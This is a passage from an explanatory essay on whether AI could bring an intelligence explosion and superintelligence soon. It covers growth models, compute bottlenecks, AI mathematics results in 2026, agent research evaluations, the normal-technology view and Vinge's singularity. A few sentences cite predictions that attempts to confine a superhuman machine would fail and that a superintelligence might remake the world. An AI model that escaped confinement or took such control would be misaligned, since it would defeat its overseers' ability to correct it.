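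If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only the share of tasks AI can do grows, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding AI labour. In the model, AI never automates every task, but progress can still accelerate if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimated that share by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the distribution of METR's task lengths. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the required 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and that METR's test tasks are similar in length to real research tasks. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the horizons on OpenAI's and Google's own research were much shorter.

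Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, and both conditions hold in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produces an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could therefore reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing how fast their models are becoming more efficient.

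### Experiments on a fixed supply of chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this constraint. The outcome depends on how easily researchers can substitute extra thought for extra computation, for example by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution.

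If the elasticity is above 1, labour can increasingly replace computation. In the growth model, *s* then approaches 1, and returns above 1 are enough for acceleration. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *s* stays constant. Cotra used this case, the Cobb–Douglas formula, to infer a tenfold labour speed-up. She assumed that labour and computation are equally important, which makes *s* one half. Returns then have to exceed 2, and none of the central estimates Tadepalli collected are that high. A large labour speed-up today could therefore occur even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself on a fixed supply of chips.

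If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of experiments limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. When labour and computation start out equally important, unlimited labour could only double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, but could raise it 16-fold at 0.8. In the second case, a company's research might accelerate for some time before the shortage of experiments became obvious. Whitfill and Wu show that with any elasticity below 1, sustained acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

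One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies respond by buying much more computation per researcher, one can easily be substituted for the other. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which favours an explosion.

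Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of computation with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because experiments must get bigger as the best models do. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the same 27 observations gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

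The data are too poor to show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computation in 2024, which put research at a third of the amount used for training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second method therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that same year, nine times as much as final training runs. Even the favourable result of 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently.

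AI could ease the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. A one-time gain would raise the limit but not remove it, so AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions. Eth and Davidson also consider the months it takes to train each new model from scratch, and conclude that both obstacles have possible workarounds.

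METR has some direct evidence of how much additional AI labour helps today. It paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Each 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that the agents soon run out of ideas, and that a company would need better agents, as well as more of them, to keep making progress.

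### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Some improvements to algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for initial training 1.5-fold a year at small scales and 2.5-fold at the largest. Past progress may therefore have depended on companies doing ever larger training runs, in which case software would improve more slowly if those runs stopped growing.

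Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let *A* be software quality and *T* be training computation. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, so better software always helps. Suppose instead that capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* above 100 has no further effect until the company increases *T* by buying more chips.

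But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because that is where they looked. A company that expects to have ten times as much computation next year has little reason to search for the best use of what it has now. If chips became scarce, AI researchers could concentrate on small training runs, as many university laboratories already do. We cannot tell from the historical record how well this would work, because no leading company has had to try it.

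### Davidson's update

A week after METR's report on Anthropic, Davidson published how it had changed his views. He now thought shorter timelines were much more likely, because AI was already better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He thought an intelligence explosion was only moderately more likely, because it depends on each of three links in the feedback loop.

- **From a higher capability index to more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour.
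- **From more labour to more research effort.** He made only a minor change here, because a bottleneck from experiments could still appear later.
- **From more effort to a higher index.** He now thinks this link is a little stronger, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning.

The ceilings on research effort show roughly which bottlenecks the evidence excludes. Cotra calculates that for overall progress to double, algorithms must improve about three times as fast. An elasticity of 0.5 would have made that threefold speedup impossible, because research effort could at most have doubled. An elasticity of 0.8 allows the speedup but still stops an explosion later. Davidson thinks such late bottlenecks were always the most plausible.

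He also warns that progress might be much slower if new algorithms appear only at new scales. METR said it foresaw no bottleneck, which counts against this, but its statement covers only the next year, when Anthropic will presumably keep adding chips.

Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to treat the last link as stronger instead, because something made progress faster. This argument would hold if the other inputs had grown no faster than before. But Tadepalli suspects that computing power for experiments did grow faster, which would explain part of the acceleration without making any link stronger. Such growth could not speed up a loop running on a fixed supply of chips.

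Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way", and he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerates further, and he thinks society is unprepared for that speed-up too.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which one is false:

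1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise has an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so his argument could be right even if every forecast for 2027 is wrong.

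He supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. For the second, he argues that developers will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can improve, such as machine learning. Reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have a cleverer child by getting better at it.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. He thinks such diminishing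 returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

He replies that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design ability small, yet Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

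Thorstad makes two good objections to this example. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is no evidence that gains stay proportionate over many generations. The example also relies on equating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and his achievements suggest that his design ability was far above average.

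Thorstad argues more broadly that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He doubts it mainly because ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because growing research effort made up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

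The growth model already includes diminishing productivity, as the exponent *b*, and diminishing productivity prevents acceleration only if it outweighs the growth in the workforce. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in transistor count, far above the threshold of one, although chips did not do the research that improved them. The drug figures look much worse, and published estimates for AI software lie between the two.

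Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. For instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers accepts that his argument can fail if intelligence is measured on a different scale. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because their condition depends on the product of two numbers, how much research effort a gain in capability adds and how much capability that effort produces. Changing the scale alters both numbers but not their product.

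Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. One step that AI cannot speed up is enough to slow the whole process, and the growth of transistor counts required factories that cost billions of dollars. Chalmers's argument only requires growth to continue for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence. That is a reason to expect superintelligence is possible, but it is little evidence about whether research on a fixed supply of chips would get there quickly.

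In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers conceded that he had no conclusive argument and that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He also repeated a teacher's parody, in which a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at everything including training teachers, trains even better teachers and starts a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects such an explosion, since a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

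Chalmers thinks speed and numbers could have nearly the same effect even if the thesis fails. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being wouldn't need a new kind of intelligence, only chips fast enough to run it, though it would still have to wait for the results of any experiments its ideas required.

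## Does skill at AI research extend to every other domain?

An AI that outdid every human AI researcher would still be superhuman in only one field. A superintelligence has to beat the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, including law, diplomacy, medicine and running a company. The argument for early arrival therefore also depends on the premise that an AI which excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else.

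The evidence of acceleration comes mostly from checkable tasks, in which a program, a proof checker or a grading model can easily verify whether an answer is right. Open-ended tasks have no such test. To judge whether a research question was worth asking, or whether a company chose the right market, people rely on experience and often wait years for the result. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon has to explain how AI will progress from doing checkable tasks well to doing open-ended ones well.

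### The mathematical results of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI said this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield. It was a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics, which is some evidence that general training carries over to specialist work.

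In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars". People may have done more than choose the problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been doing closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from them.

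A month later OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

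The best-known result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros are all in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had ruled them out only in narrowing slivers along the edges. OpenAI's model ruled them out in the outer eighth on each side, though doing so took more than the standard procedure. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

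On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

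AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the leading systems "superhuman" at finding such solutions. The skill also extends across branches of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite technique of his, borrowed from ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

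Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because failed attempts cost little. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, which is cheap for a result that mathematicians had been unable to reach. But a 6% success rate is useful only if someone can identify the successes. Lean can automatically confirm a finished formal proof, and 42% of the results came with a complete one. If an AI wrote 4,000 business strategies and 230 were brilliant, nobody could quickly identify the brilliant ones.

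### Training an AI for other fields

The argument for transfer is that making an AI good at law or medicine is itself a problem in AI research, so an AI that does this research doesn't need to know either field already. To teach a model a new skill, developers collect examples, build practice tasks, find a way to grade the answers and train the model. If an AI could do this better than any human team, it could do it for hundreds of fields at the same time. It could also look for training methods that need fewer examples, which would help most in fields where examples are scarce.

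The AI Futures Project includes this idea in its milestones. Top-Expert-Dominating AI gets three months to prepare, so it can start without the skills as long as it can acquire them in that time. In the group's November forecasts, going from one field to nearly all of them may take only months.

Developers already make some open-ended work checkable. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept an AI's change to the code. A change can pass every automatic test and still be badly organised or include alterations nobody requested. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 leading open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each change is graded using hidden tests and a maintainer's written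 criteria, so no maintainer has to judge each one.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score among the models compared. By this measure, the best model's changes are good enough to merge only about half the time, even in programming, the field AI companies have worked on hardest. But once maintainers write down their criteria, developers can train models to meet similar ones.

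Writing such criteria takes a lot of expert time. One part of version 1.1 contains 100 tasks, which would take 4,000 hours at 40 hours each, or about two years of full-time work. The case for rapid transfer depends on AI being able to do most of this work itself. That is plausible where experts have left a long record of their decisions, as software maintainers have, but less plausible where experts cannot explain how they decide.

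### Research without an answer key

AI research is partly open-ended, and AI has done much worse at that part. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, a test they call a shadow evaluation. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

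The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. An AI reviewer never accepted their drafts in dozens of rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

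Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. The agents' instructions and tools may also have held them back. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*, mentions experts who think tighter controls on the agents would fix some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who co-led the study, concludes that full automation of open-ended research is a long way off.

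A test with a numerical score gave a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Because improvement was easy to measure, a lack of clear feedback cannot explain the failure; the models did not come up with a good enough idea.

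Both tests are stronger evidence against the earlier premise, that AI will soon fully automate AI research, than against the claim that skill at AI research transfers to other domains. A Superhuman AI Researcher would pass them by definition, so anyone who expects one in 2027 already accepts that AI will learn at least one kind of open-ended work. But AI research is easier to practise than most open-ended work, because most experiments run on a computer and finish in hours or days.

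### Mistakes on easy tasks

AI also fails at things that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the Google researchers could measure consistency as well as average accuracy.

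The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If its errors are random, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time, and will complete a hundred steps without an error only 5% of the time. To succeed at long projects, an AI therefore has to notice and correct its mistakes, as people do.

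Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a larger gap with 2,876 visual tasks that people find easy. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of them with three attempts at each, and the best result on the counting tasks was 27.5%.

Failures at counting objects in a picture are a weaker objection to transfer than the failed research projects, although a system that cannot count them reliably is not superhuman in every cognitive domain. A program can generate millions of pictures with a known number of mugs and grade every answer, so perception is a skill that AI researchers can check and know how to train. They can't generate and grade examples this way for the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

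### Tacit knowledge and slow feedback

Some skills are difficult to train because nobody has written them down. The mathematician Auffinger, who spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, computer scientists and physicists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that the intuition needed to set up a new biology experiment "feels like witchcraft to me". Biologists pick up much of this tacit knowledge at the bench, and published papers leave most of it out. An AI that had read every paper would still lack it, although it could learn some of it by watching recordings of laboratory work or directing experiments itself.

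Other skills are slow to learn because the results arrive slowly. A political strategist finds out whether a campaign worked on election day, and an investor in new companies may wait ten years. AI can play millions of chess games against itself in a day, but it can't practice on millions of real elections. A simulated electorate would help only as far as it behaved like the real one, and checking that requires real elections.

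But human experts face the same delays, and an AI only has to outperform them. A strategist may work on ten national campaigns in a career, while an AI could study every recorded campaign. Humans, however, learn much more from each example than current models do, which is part of what Patel conceded to the reader who saw no sign of rapid change at work. So whether AI can quickly master fields with slow feedback depends largely on whether AI researchers can get models to learn from far fewer examples.

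Researchers may be able to check solutions to that problem by training a model on records up to 2015, testing its predictions against what happened afterwards, and repeating this with different methods and fields. Such tests take days. They work less well for decisions than for forecasts, because the records do not show what would have happened if a government or company had chosen differently.

### AI as a normal technology

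Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan have a broader objection. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both changed the world. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They expect AI to spread slowly, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

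Their position separates capability (what a model can do) from effect (what changes in the world as a result). The mathematical results show how much the two can differ. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but was sure that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. In his view, the effects therefore depend on how fast people learn, unless they leave the job of understanding to AI as well.

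In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with more emphasis on how fast AI is improving. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want early warnings of it. But they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI affects society. They criticise both people who ignore these bottlenecks and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and resist any technology that would disrupt them.

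They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Performance on checkable tasks has certainly risen fast, but to show that the gap is growing, they would need to measure open-ended work at different times, and the shadow evaluations are their first results. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the evaluations with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the scores rise from 1 and 2 to 4 or 5, performance on open-ended tasks was probably just a year or so behind performance on checkable ones.

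Critics of the normal-technology view think it underestimates how unusual AI is. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would not show the essay is wrong. A better objection is that electricity could not redesign factories or persuade their owners to install it, whereas a superintelligence could do the work that makes adoption slow, such as retraining staff, rewriting software and drafting the safety case for a regulator. It could also run new companies that compete with the slow ones. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that laws, professional rules and public trust still change at a human pace, and that new companies have to obey the same laws.

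The normal-technology argument is weakest when applied to AI companies. Anthropic doesn't need a hospital, a court or a regulator to change its habits before it uses Claude to improve Claude. Slow institutions would do little to delay an intelligence explosion inside a company, even if they delayed most of its effects elsewhere. So the argument gives more reason to doubt that "all bets are off" soon after superintelligence arrives than to doubt that superintelligence will arrive early.

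### A hard case: drug development

Drug development, an example used by Kapoor and colleagues, combines work that AI does well with steps that take time for biological and legal reasons. Some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. The table uses invented round figures to show what would happen if all the thinking took no time.

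| Step | Assumed time now | If thinking were instant | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the body and design a molecule | 3 years | 1 year | Making compounds and testing them on cells |
| Test safety in the laboratory and in animals | 1.5 years | 1 year | Waiting for harmful effects to appear |
| Run small trials in people | 3 years | 2.5 years | Recruiting patients and raising doses carefully |
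| Run a large trial | 3 years | 2.5 years | Recruiting more patients and following their health |
| Get approval | 1 year | 0.5 years | Official review |
| Total | 11.5 years | 7.5 years | |

Infinitely fast thinking would shorten the whole process by only about a third, but better thinking could do more. Suppose one in ten drugs entering human trials now succeeds, and an AI chose and designed drugs so well that half of them did. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many medicines, although each would still take years.

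More powerful drugs would also need smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. If a 30-month trial spent 18 months recruiting patients and a year following them, recruiting would shrink to about 4.5 months. The follow-up would still take a year, so the trial would last about 16.5 months. Follow-up would take far longer for a drug meant to prevent dementia over a decade, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the outcome.

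Kapoor and colleagues start from the bottleneck and ask whether institutions could make testing faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. An AI could help build the simulations, but a regulator would want evidence that they predict what happens in patients, and that evidence comes from trials. Past trials could supply some of it immediately, but they would be a poor guide to a drug that works in a completely new way.

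An AI could therefore become better than any human at designing drugs years before one of its drugs reached a pharmacy. It would count as superhuman in that domain because the definition concerns ability, not the number of people cured. It is less clear whether the AI could become that good without data from new trials. It could learn quickly if chemistry, cell experiments and old trial records contain enough information to predict how a drug will act in a person. Otherwise, it would have to learn from new trials, some of which would take years to produce results.

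## What "all bets are off" claims, and what can be predicted about a smarter mind

"All bets are off" is an everyday idiom, and nobody is known to have introduced it to the debate about superintelligence. Well-known people have used similar phrases. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in a Davos conversation on a World Economic Forum podcast that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory". Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the future becomes "very hazy" once AIs are vastly more capable than people. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in July 2026, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said much the same on a podcast. Gary Marcus complained in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that none of the chief executives who talk this way has defined what they mean.

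The complaint is fair, because the idiom has at least four meanings, and each depends on different facts.

| Reading | Meaning | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Total unpredictability | Nobody can say anything useful about the world after superintelligence | People can foresee neither what a smarter mind will do nor what will result, and its acts decide everything important |
| Broken trends | Past growth rates and frequencies are no guide to the future | Whatever produced those figures changes, for example because machines take over research from people |
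| Extreme outcomes | The future holds extinction or abundance, with little in between | A superintelligence can remake the world, and nothing keeps its effects moderate |
| Lapsed agreements | Contracts, treaties and laws stop binding anyone | Those in power no longer need to honour them, or nobody can enforce them |

In a betting shop, "all bets are off" means that the bookmaker cancels the wagers, which is closest to the sense that earlier agreements have lapsed. In writing about AI, it usually means total unpredictability. Cook (2026) writes of a superintelligence in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* that "By definition, no one will have any idea what it can do". Two sentences later, he predicts that it will probably care no more about people than people care about ants or spiders. These statements conflict, and people often make the same mistake when they call a superintelligence unpredictable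 but expect it to bring extinction or abundance.

### Vinge's opaque wall

The idea of total unpredictability goes back to Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction. He first published on the subject in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The version people still cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

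Vinge reasoned from evolution. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works, because each change has to succeed or fail in the real world. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from other animals. He called their arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science fiction writers noticed the problem first. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds they could not write about.

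He also said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. Most early forecasts of human-level AI have long expired, but this one has about four years left.

Vinge treated the wall in his essay as an obstacle to detailed stories about the future, but he still made many predictions about what lay beyond it. He expected competition between countries and companies to defeat any ban, and he expected attempts to confine a superhuman machine to fail. He thought the most advanced minds would copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate much faster than speech allows. Humans, he thought, might die out or survive in minor roles. He also thought people could influence the result by setting the initial conditions, though they might not know which choices would help. In 2007 he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

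He cites an older remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, about a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". This is a claim about how people will live, and it could be true even if someone had predicted every detail. It is closer to saying that trends will break or agreements will lapse than to saying that we can't see what comes next.

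Yudkowsky's three schools of singularity thinking help separate total unpredictability from broken trends. Only the strong form of the event horizon school, which holds that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", claims total unpredictability. Its modest form holds that the future will be far weirder than most science fiction. The accelerating change school, in its modest form, holds that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect, which is a mild version of the claim that trends will break. The intelligence explosion school gives a reason for trends to break, but neither it nor Chalmers's version of its argument requires the result to be unpredictable.

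Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) uses Vinge's vocabulary to express a very different outlook. Altman wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon and that takeoff had begun. He predicted new kinds of AI system for each of the next few years. He expected enormous change, but thought most of daily life would stay recognisable, with people in the 2030s still loving their families and swimming in lakes. If the future past the event horizon were as unpredictable as the strong claim implies, Altman could not have known any of this.

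### Does a forecaster have to be as smart?

The argument for total unpredictability has two parts, which are easier to judge separately:

1. To know what a smarter agent will do, a person would have to be at least as smart as the agent.
2. No person will be as smart as a superintelligence.
3. So no person can know what it will do.
4. What it does will determine the future.
5. So nobody can predict the future after it arrives.

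In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof of the first part, up to step 3. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

In his proof, Yampolskiy concludes only that nobody can predict the system's specific actions "precisely and consistently". This means that any human forecaster will miss some of them, but many others may be easy to predict. If a chess player in check has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it, however strong the player is. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than random guessing.

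People can also use machines to predict what they could not work out unaided. To predict Stockfish's next move, someone can run a second copy with the same settings. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that the builder of a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". This method would be less useful with a superintelligence, because the copy might itself be dangerous to run, and because an agent's behaviour in the real world depends on surroundings that nobody can copy completely.

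Yampolskiy's proof also doesn't distinguish between a faster mind and a better one, though the difference matters greatly for what people could check. Vinge called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and a mind of better quality "strong superhumanity". A weakly superhuman mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in one of their weeks. They couldn't keep up, but they could in principle follow each step afterwards, because none would be beyond a human. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. A strongly superhuman mind could likewise take steps that no human could follow, however much time they had.

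Yampolskiy also cites general results from computer science, such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever produce a given output. The theorem is a reason to doubt guarantees about software in general, but it has little to do with intelligence, since it applies to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones. Programmers also still prove useful facts about particular programs.

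Even if we grant steps 1 to 3, the conclusion also needs step 4 and the assumption that a person who can't predict an agent's actions can't predict their result. That assumption is wrong, as chess shows.

### Chess ratings and the likely winner

In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur can predict either player's next move only by guessing the best move, so the guess would be the same for both players in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is better changes the amateur's prediction of who will win, but not of any single move.

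Chess ratings turn that belief into a number. In the Elo system, if one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a gap of 400 points, for example, this is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
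| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

As the gap in skill between two players widens, a spectator becomes less able to predict the stronger player's moves but more confident that that player will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination after Vinge, and rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. In Yudkowsky's example, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know which way the car will turn at any junction, but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of town.

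The visitor does have to know, however, that the friend wants to get there, is competent at planning and knows the city well enough. In chess, the rules set the goal. A superintelligence is competent by definition, but its goal may be unknown. In that case, people can predict only that whatever the system is trying to bring about will probably happen. That prediction is the same whether the system is trying to cure malaria or to cover the planet in data centres, so on its own it gives people almost nothing to plan around.

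Bostrom, whose comment on Vinge is quoted by Yampolskiy, thought that people could fill this gap. Humans will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. A forecaster could list the values its most influential creators might hold and predict that the world will settle into a state that one of those values favours. This would work only if developers can give an AI the values they intend, which is disputed.

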